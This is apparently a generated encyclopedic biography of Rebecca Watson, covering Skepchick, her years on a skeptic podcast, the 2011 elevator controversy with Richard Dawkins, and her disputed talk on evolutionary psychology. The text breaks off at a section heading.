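# Rebecca Watson: founder of Skepchick, podcaster and YouTube skeptic

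## Founding Skepchick and joining the podcast, 2005–2010

Rebecca Watson (born 1980) is an American writer and video maker who founded the website Skepchick in 2005 and was a panelist on the weekly science podcast *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe* (SGU) from 2006 to 2014. Both are part of the skeptic movement, a loose network of organisations, conferences, magazines and podcasts whose members test paranormal, medical and other doubtful claims against evidence. Many people outside the movement know her only for a short remark in a 2011 video, which set off a long dispute about sexism among skeptics and atheists. By then she had spent six years trying to bring more women into the movement.

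### The skeptic movement in the mid-2000s

In Slate (2012), Watson described her fellow skeptics as people who enjoy seeing psychics, homeopaths and other charlatans exposed, and estimated that there were hundreds of thousands of them worldwide. One of their main organisations, the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry, dates from 1976, and its fellows have included Isaac Asimov and Carl Sagan. Local groups did much of the everyday work. *Folklore and the Rise of Moderation Among Organized Skeptics* (Hall, 2000) describes a workshop in Maryland where one such group concentrated on lobbying, writing for the public and challenging bad scientific claims. For Watson, the central figure was James Randi, a stage magician who offered a million dollars to anyone able to prove paranormal powers. His foundation ran a busy online forum and a conference, The Amaz!ng Meeting (TAM), which drew skeptics to Las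 Vegas.

The skeptical movement overlapped with New Atheism, the outspoken criticism of religion associated with Richard Dawkins and other best-selling authors, but not everyone in it welcomed the overlap. Steven Novella, the neurologist who hosts the SGU, held that science can only be agnostic about untestable claims, and said in the New England Skeptical Society's *Skepticism and Religion* (2010) that he regularly had to restate this position. Skeptics had a similar tension with humanists, who try to build an ethics without religion. Lippard (2007), in *Skepticism on the Internet in 1996*, called humanists and skeptics distinct groups with some shared members, and recalled that many leaders of regional skeptic groups had opposed Paul Kurtz's attempt to combine them.

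The same people often attended both skeptic and atheist events. According to Watson, most skeptics were atheists. Christopher Hitchens, one of the New Atheist authors, had appeared at TAM by early 2007. A quarrel among skeptics could therefore spread quickly to organised atheism.

Few women attended skeptic events, and people in the movement had noticed long before Watson arrived. Gibson (1999), in *Where the Girls Aren't*, reported that there was never a line for the ladies' room at conferences in three American cities. She asked a dozen female skeptics why. Some said that girls are taught to avoid conflict, whereas skepticism involves contradicting people. Others blamed sexism, including a co-founder of a Colorado group who said that after she married, fellow members began to treat her as a volunteer who needed male direction. She also complained of single-minded talkers who cornered a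 woman and monopolised her evening. Gibson warned that she was generalising freely, and her interviewees had all stayed in the movement, so they could not speak for women who had left.

The shortage of women mattered both as a question of fairness and because skeptics wanted to reach the public. Gibson's interviewees pointed to subjects of direct concern to women that the groups could have taken up, such as the litigation over breast implants. The astronomer Phil Plait, a regular at TAM, connected the shortage with the low numbers of women in science.

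### From a calendar to a website

Watson came to the movement by way of magic. She worked in a magic shop and performed as a magician while she studied communication at Boston University, where she graduated in 2002, and she met Randi in those years. Her active part began in 2004 with a wedding. Two friends asked her to officiate, and since she had no idea how an atheist goes about that, she signed up to Randi's forum to ask. The forum led her to TAM, where, as she recalled on Skepchick in 2023, she found only a handful of women among the men. (The Broward Palm Beach New Times reported in 2008 that her first Randi event was a cruise to Alaska. Her own account has TAM, and so does a 2009 profile in The Phoenix, a Boston newspaper, which dates the visit to 2005.)

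Women on the forum called one another "skepchicks". In an essay that the Skeptics Society published in November 2005, Watson wrote that she and a few dozen other women had begun a pin-up calendar that February on a small private site where they could talk among themselves. They hoped to sell a few copies to friends and pay for a scholarship for one skeptical woman in need. The calendar made the word known, but Watson had not invented the word or the idea of a skepchick calendar. Six years earlier, Gibson had quoted a participant in a "Skepchicks '99 Calendar".

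Watson required the photographs to be black and white, with artistic merit and nothing lewd, but she didn't require the women to show their faces or give their names. The models were amateurs from their twenties to their fifties who mostly took their own pictures. The first photograph arrived the next day, from a woman who had balanced her camera on the edge of a bathtub and at one point knocked it into the water. Collecting the other eleven took seven months, and half of the women who had volunteered dropped out.

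The calendar went on sale in September 2005 through a new website, skepchick.org. Watson needed a name for the bank account and hurriedly chose "Skepchicks, Intl." Some buyers sent notes with their orders saying they had been waiting for an organisation like this, and a father wrote to ask how his teenage daughter could take part. Because of this response, Watson decided to keep the organisation going after the fundraiser.

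Some people objected at once. One woman refused to support the project because she did not trust Watson's group to make it tasteful, although she had been planning a fully nude calendar herself. Another asked what it had to do with skepticism. Watson wrote that the most common complaint was that the women were using their bodies to make money. Critics added that people would now find it harder to take the women seriously. Watson replied that the women were also using their brains and creativity, and that the only people who did not take them seriously were the ones complaining.

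She was retelling her critics' case and ended with her own reply. It fairly answers the charge of frivolity, since the women controlled the pictures and the money had a serious purpose. It less convincingly answers a woman who disliked the way men at skeptic events looked at her. Watson had described in her own essay how the scarcity of women led to a "peculiar deification" of any woman who joined a skeptic forum, and a pin-up calendar was unlikely to discourage that. According to Chesworth in *Meet the Skepchicks*, the new organisation's slogan was "smart is sexy".

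The calendar worked as a fundraiser. Plait reported in *Naked skepticism* that the first edition sold out quickly and that several women got to TAM who could not otherwise have gone. The following year Watson added a men's calendar, "Skepdudes", for which both Randi and Plait posed, which partly answered the complaint that only women were on display. Plait noted in Discover's *More naked skepticism* that new editions of both calendars were on sale in the summer of 2008. Watson later came to agree with the critics, at least in part, writing in her 2023 retrospective that she no longer liked the idea of a "nudie calendar".

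The website began as a shop, and its first addition was a forum. In January 2006 Watson launched a monthly online magazine there with news, articles and reviews. She started a blog the same year, reluctantly by her own account, because blogs were displacing online magazines, and it soon replaced the magazine. When writing alone became too much, she recruited friends, including the entomologist Gwen Pearson, and then women she met at conferences. The site carried no advertising until the friend who hosted it for free mentioned that it was costing him $100 a month. Watson then ran advertisements and paid each writer what that writer's posts earned.

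Watson told Chesworth at the launch that the organisation existed to promote "skepticism and critical thinking among women around the world". Chesworth, who worked for the Committee for Skeptical Inquiry and was a Skepchick herself, added that it was mainly for women who might never have heard of the skeptical movement. Skepchick's *About Us* describes the aim slightly differently, as discussing science and skepticism "from a woman's perspective", and lists progressive politics, feminism and social justice as later additions. The early blog was lighter. The Phoenix said it covered psychics, self-image and "anything on Oprah, pretty much", with particular attention to nonsense sold to women. Watson later added sister sites, starting with one for teenagers, and had dozens of writers by about 2012. She closed the network in 2023.

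She also put pressure on conference organisers. When the programme for the sixth TAM appeared in early 2008, she complained publicly that so few of the speakers were women. A Harvard humanist blog took her side in *Women in Humanism/Atheism/Skepticism* (2008). It admitted that men had also outnumbered women at Harvard's conference the previous April, where Watson had spoken.

Watson thought the campaign had changed who came. In Skepchick's *TAM Success!*, written after the 2011 meeting, she reported that 15 women had attended on scholarships that year and repeated a rumour that women made up about 40 per cent of the audience, compared with roughly 25 per cent at her first TAM. Even if the rumour was accurate, 15 people could not account for a rise that large at a large conference, though the site's publicity and its work with organisers may have done more than the scholarships. She also recorded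 the embarrassment of a reader pointing out that the first batch of scholarship winners were all white. Watson conceded that nobody had thought about race, and the group found three women of colour to send.

### The podcast

Novella started the SGU in May 2005 with his brothers Bob and Jay and two friends, Perry DeAngelis and Evan Bernstein, as the official podcast of the New England Skeptical Society. Watson first appeared on it in March 2006, when they interviewed her about Skepchick for episode 33. She returned in episode 36 as a regular member and the only woman on the panel. By The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe's *SGU Episode 48* (2006), recorded that June, Novella was routinely introducing her alongside the other "rogues", the show's name for its panellists.

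A panellist's job was mostly to talk. Each week the group discussed science news and recent claims about ghosts, creationism or miracle cures, then usually interviewed a guest. In a regular game called "Science or Fiction", Novella read out several surprising items and the others tried to pick the false one. Guests in Watson's first years included the former president Jimmy Carter and Neal Adams, who believed that the Earth is hollow and expanding. Panellists needed to be able to question a claim in ordinary language and be good company for more than an hour, but they did not need scientific training. Watson had none, and she later pointed out in Slate that three of her co-hosts were not scientists either.

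The podcast gave her a far larger audience than a blog with no budget was likely to find. In August 2008, *Vue Weekly*, a Canadian newspaper excerpted in Skepchick's *Also Seen In*, reported that the show had about 40,000 listeners a week and was consistently among the ten most popular science podcasts on iTunes. Watson had given the same listener figure two months earlier. She used some of that attention to promote in-person groups. In 2008 she started a Boston branch of Skeptics in the Pub, a series of talks in bars that began in London, and about 70 people came to the first Boston event.

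The asteroid 153289 Rebeccawatson, which David Healy discovered in 2001, is named after her. Its official citation, which appears in radiostar.club's *Rebecca Watson*, credits her with promoting science through radio, podcasts and a blog.

### The Public Radio Talent Quest

The radio work in that citation came out of the Public Radio Talent Quest, a contest Watson entered in May 2007. The Public Radio Exchange (PRX), which distributes programmes to American stations, ran the contest to find new hosts. Entrants submitted a two-minute recording and the public voted online. A later round called for a five-minute sample of the show each contestant wanted to make, and Watson (2007), in *What show do you want to hear?*, asked her readers for ideas.

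She won the popular vote in every round, partly because she could mobilise many followers. She already had a blog and a podcast, and Plait asked his readers to vote for her in a Discover post, *Rebecca*. The judges had favoured others. An observer quoted in Skepchick's *Meta Stuff* called her "a popular pick" and not the judges', but thought she had earned their respect along the way.

Watson's sound editor, John Huntington, explained in *Curiosity Aroused Public Radio Pilot* (2007) that the three winners each received a producer and $10,000 to make an hour-long pilot. For hers, "Curiosity, Aroused", Watson looked into a scare about lead in lipstick, joined a ghost tour, visited a psychic fair and interviewed the psychologist Richard Wiseman. *The Boston Globe* called it "both smart and funny" and compared it with the best public radio then on the air.

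The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), which distributed federal money to public stations and producers, funded a full year of programmes by the other two winners, Al Letson and Glynn Washington, but turned Watson down. She wrote in Skepchick's *(Not) On The Radio* (2008) that she was surprised, because more stations had picked up her pilot than the other two combined. If her count is right, it is better evidence of the pilot's appeal than the online vote, since the programmers at those stations had no reason to be fans of hers. She gave no reason for the refusal. Some of her readers suspected that the CPB didn't care what the public wanted, but their only evidence was the outcome.

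Richard Paul, who produced the pilot, explained in the comments under her post why she could not just offer the show to another station. Public stations seldom paid to create such programmes, so producers had to raise the money themselves. Paul put the amount at $500,000. A CPB grant was valuable largely because it persuaded other funders to contribute. He thought somebody would have taken on raising the rest if the CPB had given $200,000, but starting from nothing was too much for people with other jobs. Watson mentioned a possible television show and went back to her blog, podcast and pub nights.

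### The vaccination clinics

Skepchick's most practical project was a free clinic for pertussis, or whooping cough, in September 2010 at Dragon*Con, a science fiction and fantasy convention in Atlanta that drew about 40,000 people. Someone suggested the clinic in a group chat about three weeks beforehand, and members of the site other than Watson did most of the organising. Pertussis was then spreading in several states. By the middle of that month, California alone had reported more than 4,000 cases and the deaths of nine infants. Babies are not fully protected until they have had at least three doses of vaccine, and they often catch the disease from adults who do not know they have it.

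In Skepchick's *Beyond Anti-Vax* (2010), an organiser describes how the clinic came together. She wrote to William Atkinson, an epidemiologist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention whom she had met at TAM, and he put the group in touch with health officials in Georgia, who supplied nurses and vaccine for free. It was too late to get a room at the convention, so the group rented an empty clothes shop in the mall next door. The budget for rent, posters and leaflets was $1,500, according to the appeal on Skepchick. The Women Thinking Free Foundation, a new group led by the Skepchick writer Elyse Anders, had already raised $800, and readers gave the rest in under two days.

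The nurses vaccinated 203 people. Atkinson had wanted to reach men aged 20 to 39, and the organiser judged that they had done so "pretty much on the nose". Her figures are consistent with that but don't prove it. She counted 118 men and 135 people aged 20 to 39, but not how many people were in both groups, so the number of men in that age range could have been anywhere from 50 to 118.

She also disagreed with the usual skeptic explanation of outbreaks, arguing that parents who refuse vaccines were not the main cause, because childhood vaccination rates remained high. She thought the larger problem was adults who had never heard of the booster, which only about 6 per cent of adults had received. One reader objected that the disease could still persist in pockets of vaccine refusal. A contributor to Science-Based Medicine, a blog on medical evidence, thought the clinic would probably have a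 greater long-term effect than a recent effort by the magicians Penn and Teller.

The two groups repeated the clinic at TAM in Las Vegas on 16 July 2011, this time inside the conference hotel, and vaccinated 299 people from 40 states and 11 other countries. In her report on the meeting, Watson gave that total and wrote that she was relieved nobody had acted on the threats made beforehand. She had received occasional threats online for years, but they had become far more frequent since her video the previous month about an elevator in Dublin.

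## The elevator remark and the dispute that followed, 2011–2014

### Dublin

In early June 2011 Watson was in Dublin for the World Atheist Convention, where she was to join Dawkins and the American activist AronRa on a panel about communicating atheism. She had planned to talk about blogging and podcasting, but changed her subject because of a panel on women atheist activists a few hours earlier. The moderator of that panel had asked why fewer women than men came to atheist conferences. The philosopher Kazez (2011) recounts in *Feminism and Atheism* that the first speaker, Paula Kirby, answered from her own years in the movement. Kirby had not seen men holding women back, and she disliked the idea that women would be scared off by a male-dominated movement. An attendee who commented on Why Evolution Is True's *Dublin panel* (2011) found the speakers' message inspiring but hoped that Watson's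 response would soon be online too.

Watson told the audience at her own panel that Kirby was arguing from ignorance (not having seen something is weak evidence that it doesn't happen) and from privilege. To show that atheist men did mistreat women, she described sexist emails some of them had sent her. In *Pics or It Didn't Happen*, a student paper on sexism among skeptics, Forester adds that Watson asked men at conferences not to treat the women there as sexual objects.

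That night she stayed in the hotel bar with other people from the convention until four in the morning, when she announced that she was exhausted and going to bed. A man who had been in the bar but had not spoken to her there got into the elevator with her. He asked her not to take it the wrong way, said he found her interesting and wanted to talk more, and invited her to his room for coffee. She declined, and he did not persist.

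It is unclear how much the man had heard. Watson evidently thought he had been at the panel, since she later described him as the one man who hadn't grasped what she said there. A commenter under Kazez's post used photographs of the bar to argue that only the people at Watson's table could have heard her say she was tired. If that is right, part of the case against him fails, but he still knew the time and that they were alone.

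### The video

On 20 June Watson posted a video called "About Mythbusters, Robot Eyes, Feminism, and Jokes". She talked about visiting the set of the TV show *MythBusters*, told her viewers how fond she was of them, and described some talks she had given. According to Geek Feminism's *Sexual harassment discussion in the atheist and skeptical communities* (2011), she turned to the Dublin convention 2 minutes 20 seconds into the video. She brought up the elevator a couple of minutes later, when she thanked everyone she had talked to at the convention except one man.

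Watson told men, "Just a word to the wise, here, guys…uh, don't do that." She explained that she had been a single woman in a foreign country, alone with the man in an elevator at 4 a.m., and had just finished telling people that it made her uncomfortable when men sexualised her. She didn't name him, accuse him of a crime or object to flirting at conferences in general.

Later retellings often exaggerate the incident. Theos' *The strange online legacy of new atheism* (2021) says a woman was "sexually harassed in an elevator" at a skeptic conference. A post on the website of AronRa, her fellow panellist, corrects this by noting that Watson reported feeling uncomfortable, and that people who say she mistook the invitation for harassment are wrong about what she said.

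### A student critic

Stef McGraw, a student activist, was among the first to disagree publicly, writing in a blog post that there was nothing wrong with the man's overture. Soon afterwards, Watson spoke at a conference for student leaders run by the Center for Inquiry (CFI), an American secularist organisation, with McGraw in the audience. Watson named McGraw, called her ignorant about feminism, and said she had confused sexual interest with sexual objectification.

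People disagreed about whether it was fair of Watson to name McGraw. Abbie Smith, a speaker at atheist conferences who wrote the blog ERV, complained in the comments under Kazez's post that Watson had abused "her position as an invited speaker" to go after someone in the audience. Smith also thought the passage served no purpose, since by Watson's own account it took up only a couple of minutes. According to another hostile commenter, Watson replied that she had named McGraw as a sign of respect. The biologist PZ Myers defended Watson on his blog, Pharyngula, in a post titled "Always name names!", and said elsewhere that she had been civil.

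Kazez, a feminist herself, thought Myers had confused manner with content. In her view, Watson had been pleasant and even funny, but had called McGraw ignorant when she should have answered McGraw's criticism. Kazez considered calling a critic ignorant a last resort and out of place between peers. One reader replied that Watson had answered McGraw's claims by showing where McGraw had misread her.

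Watson's defence has some merit, since McGraw had published her opinion and could expect a public answer to it. But the complaint about the choice of venue seems right. The two were not on equal terms, because Watson was speaking from the stage and McGraw was in the audience. Watson could have quoted the argument without naming McGraw, or replied on her own blog, where McGraw could have answered at the same length.

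### Dawkins joins in

Dawkins entered the dispute in early July, in the comments under Myers's post. He addressed an imaginary Muslim woman, "Muslima", and sarcastically told her to "stop whining" about her genital mutilation, a husband who was allowed to beat her, and the threat of death by stoning. He told her to think of her poor American sisters. One of them, he wrote, called herself "Skep'chick'", and a man had invited her to his room for coffee but "didn't lay a finger on her". Dawkins ended by telling Muslima to "grow up, or at least grow a thicker skin". Myers confirmed on Twitter that Dawkins had written the comment.

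The lawyer and writer David Allen Green objected that Dawkins was dismissing a lesser wrong because greater wrongs exist. This is a convincing reply to the Muslima comment. If a worse wrong elsewhere were enough to silence a complaint, hardly anyone could complain about anything, and skeptics couldn't criticize homeopaths or psychics while women were still being stoned. Dawkins could have made the weaker point that people have limited attention and should focus it on the worst abuses. But Watson had discussed the elevator only briefly in a rambling video, and she hadn't mentioned Islam or compared her evening with anyone else's suffering.

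Green's objection isn't decisive, because it assumes that the man in the elevator did Watson at least a small wrong, which Dawkins denied. A commenter under Hoyden About Town's *Bye bye Dawkins* (2011) recalled that someone on Myers's blog had asked Dawkins whether he meant that worse conditions in other societies were a reason not to improve one's own. Dawkins said no, and gave a different argument. Watson was probably about as offended, he wrote, as he would be if a man chewing gum got into an elevator with him. The man "does me no physical damage", so Dawkins would put up with it until one of them got out. He wrote that a physical attack would be different, but that the creepiness was only "her own interpretation" of the man's behaviour.

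This argument is harder to answer, because its conclusion follows if physical damage is the only thing that counts. But few people accept that standard elsewhere, since it would also excuse a threat that nobody carries out. The argument also relies on hindsight. Everyone knew by the time Dawkins was writing that the man had taken no for an answer, but Watson didn't know that he would when the doors closed. Plait centred his defence of her on this point in *Richard Dawkins and male privilege*, arguing that a woman in that position can't tell what the man will do, so she errs on the side of safety.

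Plait went much further than Watson had. He called the encounter "a potential sexual assault" and wrote that any woman would feel uneasy sharing an elevator late at night with a lone man, even a silent one. If so, a man who only wants to get to his floor is already part of the problem, and it is hard to see what he could do about it except take the stairs. Watson's request was easier to follow because it only required him not to invite the woman to his room.

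She answered Dawkins in a post titled "The Privilege Delusion", after his book *The God Delusion*. She wrote that she would no longer buy or recommend his books or attend his lectures, although she expected him to stay "stinking rich". She sarcastically thanked him as a "wealthy old heterosexual white man". Kazez objected to this too, because many men who fit the description sympathise with women who have suffered abuse. Watson's defenders replied that others, including Plait, had already rebutted Dawkins's reasoning, and that he had given up his right to a respectful answer when he wrote to Muslima.

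### Was it wrong to ask?

The critics made a serious argument that a man generally can't know beforehand whether a woman will welcome his invitation, so he has to ask, and that he does nothing wrong if he asks politely and accepts the answer. The atheist writer Ophelia Benson responded to a version of this argument in *A man generally cannot know* (Freethought Blogs, 2011). She put a woman's right "not to be pestered in that way" above a man's right to ask a stranger for sex.

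The setting is a better argument than Benson's ranking of rights, which may not persuade someone who thinks that one polite question isn't pestering. Lindsay Beyerstein, a journalist whose piece appears in Hoyden About Town's *More Elevatorgate* (2011), thought that any rational person should be able to see why men shouldn't proposition strangers in elevators. She reminded her fellow nerds of the "elevator pitch", the thirty-second sales talk for a brilliant invention, which depends on a listener who can't leave until the doors open. A man who can't know whether his invitation is welcome has a reason to make it where the woman can easily walk away. This man had been in the same bar as Watson, so he would have lost very little by following her advice and either speaking to her there or waiting until the next day.

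Some critics worried more about the rules that might follow than about this man. The YouTuber Thunderf00t made a video arguing that feminism was "poisoning" the skeptical community. Michael Nugent, who chaired Atheist Ireland, answered him at length in *Thunderf00t's inflammatory video of misleading personal attacks on atheist feminists*. Nugent agreed that Thunderf00t was right to raise personal autonomy as an important concern, but he didn't think the secular community was eroding it. He called the video's attacks on named women ethically wrong and a distraction from the issue.

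Other critics said that Watson was exaggerating the problem and would frighten women away from conferences. Whether that was fair depends on which of her statements one considers. In the video, she said she did not assume every woman would share her experiences, but wanted to warn and support those who might. She made a stronger claim at the student conference. After giving examples of harassment by atheist men, she said of women, as Kazez quotes her, "that's why they're not coming out to these events".

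She did not have the evidence for that, because her emails and the elevator incident show only that some women had bad experiences, not how many others stayed at home because of them. Kazez suggested that atheists might argue too much, or value candour so highly that they neglect tact. She herself avoided atheist events because of the aggressive debaters she met on atheist blogs, not because she feared harassment. She also suggested that women might be less likely to call themselves atheists. The survey figures Forester collected give this last idea some support, including one from 2001 in which 70 per cent of American atheists were male. A conference that drew evenly from that population would be mostly male however the men there behaved.

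The charge that Watson was driving women away is no better supported. DJ Grothe, who ran James Randi's foundation and therefore TAM, made a version of it in 2012. When Watson asked him for examples, he cited her remark to *USA Today* that the freethought community was "not a safe space". In *Why I Won't Be at TAM This Year* (2012) she called his claim astonishing, because as far as she knew women had only been speaking frankly about their own experiences. A warning might put some women off and reassure others that somebody was paying attention, and the quotation isn't evidence of which effect was larger.

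Forester had a more general explanation for the hostility. She argued that skeptics train themselves to distrust anecdotes and so have trouble accepting testimony as evidence, although testimony is often all that a harassed woman has. She called this "trained incapacity," a term she borrowed from the critic Kenneth Burke. Her description fits the commenter with the photographs of the bar well, but not Dawkins, who accepted every detail of Watson's story and disagreed about whether it mattered.

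### The harassment

In "The Privilege Delusion", Watson wrote that for several years before Dublin, men had been touching her without permission at conferences and sending her sexual messages and rape threats, and that this increased as her audience grew. *The Evolution of Atheism*, by the sociologist Stephen LeDrew, published in late 2015, describes the rape and murder threats that followed the video, and commenters who called women "feminazis" for speaking up. In a shorter essay in *Diversity in American Atheism*, LeDrew (2015) wrote that the hostile comments on her blog and on Twitter came mostly from other atheists. The journalist Amanda Hess reported that one man put up a website threatening to kill Watson.

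Isomaa's *YouTube Drama in an Atheist Public* (2022) also states that the video led to misogynistic harassment by atheists, although the elevator was only a minor topic in it. The article mentions this as background to a different dispute, over a 2019 video on trans women in sport, so it adds little independent evidence. People who disagreed with Watson at the time provide better confirmation. Kazez wrote in August 2011 that commenters at ERV were still "bombarding" Watson with sexual insults, and that nothing Watson had said or done justified it.

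Smith, whose blog hosted much of this, said she had used "bitch" in one specific context and considered "Twatson" a mild political jab. In her view, Watson's side had started the dispute by condescending to McGraw and calling women who disagreed "gender traitors", and she had then escalated it "for the lulz". She also thought it hypocritical for people who swore at their own opponents to complain about bad words. Some of them did swear at their opponents, but rudeness on blogs is far less serious than a death threat.

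### What changed, and what had started earlier

The elevator remark itself explains very little of the dispute's size, and accounts differ on what made it escalate. According to LeDrew, Watson's account of the incident prompted hate mail, which set off a chain reaction that drew in the movement's leaders. In Kazez's chronology, the dispute escalated only after Dawkins's comments and Watson's reply to them. Both can be partly right, since McGraw's post and the argument about the student conference came before Dawkins's comments, but he was the most famous atheist in the world and brought an audience that Watson and McGraw didn't have.

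According to LeDrew, women responded to the abuse by talking publicly about harassment and discrimination at atheist events. This eventually led to Atheism Plus, a group that wanted atheists to work on social justice as well as religion. LeDrew also writes in his book that, for the first time since New Atheism became prominent, many people who had respected Dawkins as a leader attacked him.

By 2013 several organisations, including Dawkins's foundation, had reviewed their policies on sexual harassment and discrimination. Watson's video was at most one cause. Women had also reported gender bias and inappropriate behaviour at an event that CFI sponsored, and Forester writes that discontent over mistreatment had been building for months or years before the video. The post on AronRa's site complains that people kept derailing discussions of harassment by returning to the elevator story, which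 made the whole problem look trivial. If so, the incident's fame may have slowed some of the changes that people now credit to it.

Watson was on a panel at CFI's first Women in Secularism conference, held in Washington in May 2012. Freethought Blogs' *Women in Secularism conference* (2012) puts attendance at about 200. The second conference, a year later, ended in a new dispute with CFI's chief executive, Ron Lindsay. Many people wanted the board to censure him or make him apologise properly. The board put out a brief statement instead, and Skepchick's *So Much for Center for Inquiry* mocked how short it was. Watson may also have lost invitations. In Skepchick's *My Time With Richard Dawkins*, a former event worker for the Secular Student Alliance claims that Dawkins refused to appear at an event if Watson was going to speak. This is one person's account, published on Watson's own site.

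Both sides came to see the elevator incident as the start of a split among atheists. Skeptic Ink's *Elevatorgate*, a satirical history written by an opponent six years later, calls it "how the atheist rift came to be". The sociologist Stephen LeDrew thought the division was much older. In nineteenth-century Britain, George Holyoake wanted secularists to fight inequality and was willing to work with liberal Christians, while Charles Bradlaugh, leader of the National Secular Society, and his allies saw working with believers as a betrayal. LeDrew sees a similar division today between atheists who mainly want to defend science against religion and those who object to religion because it supports oppression. He admitted in Publishers Weekly's *Sociologist Stephen LeDrew on the Rift in the Atheism Movement* that he had no large surveys to support this. Still, Watson had been complaining about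 the lack of women on conference stages since 2008, so at least the argument about women predated the incident.

### The apology

In 2014, Dawkins drew criticism for tweeting that date rape is bad but rape by a stranger at knifepoint is worse. That year he also returned to the Muslima comment. He wrote that there should be "no rivalry in victimhood" and that he was sorry for having once told American women who complained of harassment to think about the suffering of Muslim women. He then suggested that anyone who insists that all examples of a sexual crime are equally bad should consider "exactly who is belittling what".

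Dawkins had conceded Green's point almost exactly. But his apology for ranking victims did not address the chewing-gum argument, in which Watson was not a victim of anything. Watson tweeted that Dawkins had just done "the blog-equivalent of coughing into his hand while mumbling 'sorry' to me", and added, "Eh, I'll take it."

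## Conference talks and leaving the podcast, 2012–2021

Watson kept speaking at conferences throughout the dispute. In May 2012 she spoke on the Women in Secularism panel in Washington and at the World Skeptics Congress in Berlin. That November she spoke at Skepticon, a skeptic conference in Missouri, and in early December she toured New Zealand, starting at a bar in Auckland. She gave the same talk in Berlin, Missouri and New Zealand. It covered science, feminism and scepticism, which Radio New Zealand listed as her subjects when it interviewed her during the tour.

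She stayed away that year from TAM, the conference that had brought her into the movement, because of DJ Grothe's remarks. She also fell out with CFI in 2013. According to Skepchick's *Point of Inquiry Team Resigns, Launches New Show with Mother Jones*, Ron Lindsay wrote after the second Women in Secularism conference that a post of hers might be the "most intellectually dishonest piece of writing" since North Korea's last communique. The team behind CFI's podcast, *Point of Inquiry*, later resigned and started a show with the magazine *Mother Jones*.

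### "How Girls Evolved to Shop"

Evolutionary psychologists think natural selection shaped the human mind to solve problems our ancestors faced, such as finding food and choosing mates. They use those problems to predict how people think and behave now, and test the predictions with surveys and experiments.

Watson thought a lot of this was nonsense. Her Skepticon talk, "How Girls Evolved to Shop and Other Ways to Insult Women with 'Science'", lasted 48 minutes and was largely comedy. She began with a 2009 *Telegraph* article in which the psychologist David Holmes traced shopping back to skills learned by "cavemen and women". She objected that people don't inherit learned skills. Her father was a very good drummer, she said, but she had not been born playing the drums. She then told the audience that a shopping centre in Manchester had commissioned the study.

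Watson next made fun of a published paper in which Daniel Kruger and Dreyson Byker argued that men and women shop differently partly because men evolved to hunt and women to gather. Kruger had the idea on a trip to Prague, where the men in his group wanted to see the sights and the women wanted to shop. Watson also made fun of a study that linked women's preference for pink to the need to spot ripe berries, and of research on whether ovulation affects how women walk, how much strippers earn and how racist women are.

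She accused researchers of picking a behaviour, assuming it evolved, and looking for anything in the distant past that might explain it. She said they knew too little about that past, and that their theories "tend to be unfalsifiable". She also thought the results did harm by making stereotypes look natural. Near the end she described a Stanford experiment on how stereotypes discourage people, and said that stereotypes also kept minorities away from skeptic events. She had been campaigning on that subject since 2005.

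### Clint's list of errors

Edward Clint, a UCLA anthropology graduate student who researched evolutionary psychology, answered her within weeks. In *Science denialism at a skeptic conference*, he listed 25 false or misleading claims and accused her of using the same tactics as people who deny climate change. He admitted that his career might bias him. *Science Denialism at a Skeptic Conference Redux* (Skeptic Ink, 2014), a revised version, extended the list to 90.

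Watson replied once, in a comment on the blog of someone who had defended her. She was travelling and had no time for a full answer, but she accepted three corrections: Kruger worked at Michigan, not Chicago; the colour study took place in England, not China; and a survey of why people have sex had not been limited to white people. She added that she was giving the talk again the next day and was grateful for the notes. More than a year later, Clint was still complaining that she had ignored everything else.

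Much of everything else was trivial. Clint counted it against her that she showed a picture of Louis XVI while talking about Louis XIV, called a six-year-old paper recent, and used "girls" in her title for grown women. But some of the mistakes mattered, because they helped her argument. She told the audience about a speed-dating experiment in which women became "much more likely" to be unselective when they did the approaching. By Clint's figures, the share of dates they said yes to rose from 43 to 45 per cent. She also said that nobody had replicated the study of ovulation and racism, when two later papers had reported four experiments that did. (The lead author of the first study worked on both, so they were not independent checks.)

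### The science behind the jokes

Clint objected that the *Telegraph* story was no evidence against evolutionary psychology. Holmes did not work in the field, and his study was unpublished. The drumming joke was aimed at a journalist's paraphrase, which Watson had introduced as a quotation from Holmes. Watson herself had called the study marketing disguised as science, and Clint pointed out that nobody judges dentistry by toothpaste advertisements. He agreed that the story is a good example of bad reporting, and he is right that it can't also be used as an example of bad science.

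The argument resumed in 2016. Myles Power, a chemist with a YouTube channel, had made a video calling Watson dishonest. PZ Myers (2016) replied in *Myles Power’s dishonest defense of evolutionary psychology* that the shopping-centre study showed scientists had an incentive to fit their data to stereotypes. That may be true, but one commissioned study is little evidence of how often they act on it.

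Kruger and Byker were a fairer target, since they had published in an academic evolutionary psychology journal. Clint complained that Watson had mocked the trip to Prague and ignored the research, a survey of people's attitudes to shopping and how they shop. The word "museum" does not appear in the paper. Clint's criticism holds here too, because a hypothesis can come from anywhere, including a holiday. But a survey of how men and women shop can't by itself establish why they differ. Kruger and Byker acknowledged that social norms probably played a part, and that girls might get fewer chances than boys to practise finding their way around. Watson would have had a much better objection if she had cited that passage instead of mocking the trip.

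In 2012 Clint called the study of colour preferences "extremely biased" and said that any female preference for pink was cultural and recent. By 2014 he thought he had been too dismissive, and he criticised Watson for presenting the researchers' speculation about gathering as their finding. Watson had said that the study disproved itself because men in China also preferred pink. Her argument fails because the Chinese participants were living in Britain and the sexes differed in the same direction in both ethnic groups, although nearly everyone liked blue best. It was still reasonable for her to doubt the explanation about gathering berries, which the researchers had offered only as a guess.

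She was also unfair to a 1989 experiment in which young people approached strangers of the opposite sex and invited them to bed. About seven in ten men accepted and no women did. Watson suggested that the women might have feared rape and implied that the psychologists had missed this, although they had raised the risk of assault in their own conclusion.

Her general objections to the field vary in quality. She could not consistently call its theories unfalsifiable while citing experiments that she thought had refuted them. She complained that evolutionary psychologists never name the genes involved, but Darwin recognised adaptations without knowing what a gene was. Myers made a better version of the same objection. He agreed that the brain evolved, but thought selection might have produced a flexible general capacity, with people learning the details of their behaviour from those around them.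 If so, researchers need a way to tell adaptations from habits, and Myers held that evolutionary psychology had none.

That goes too far, because people in the field do sometimes test such claims and reject them. In the same month as his first post, Clint and three colleagues published a paper that tested whether men's advantage in spatial navigation is an adaptation or a side effect of something else, and they concluded against adaptation. It is fair to ask how often this happens, but neither Watson nor Myers had counted.

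### Motives

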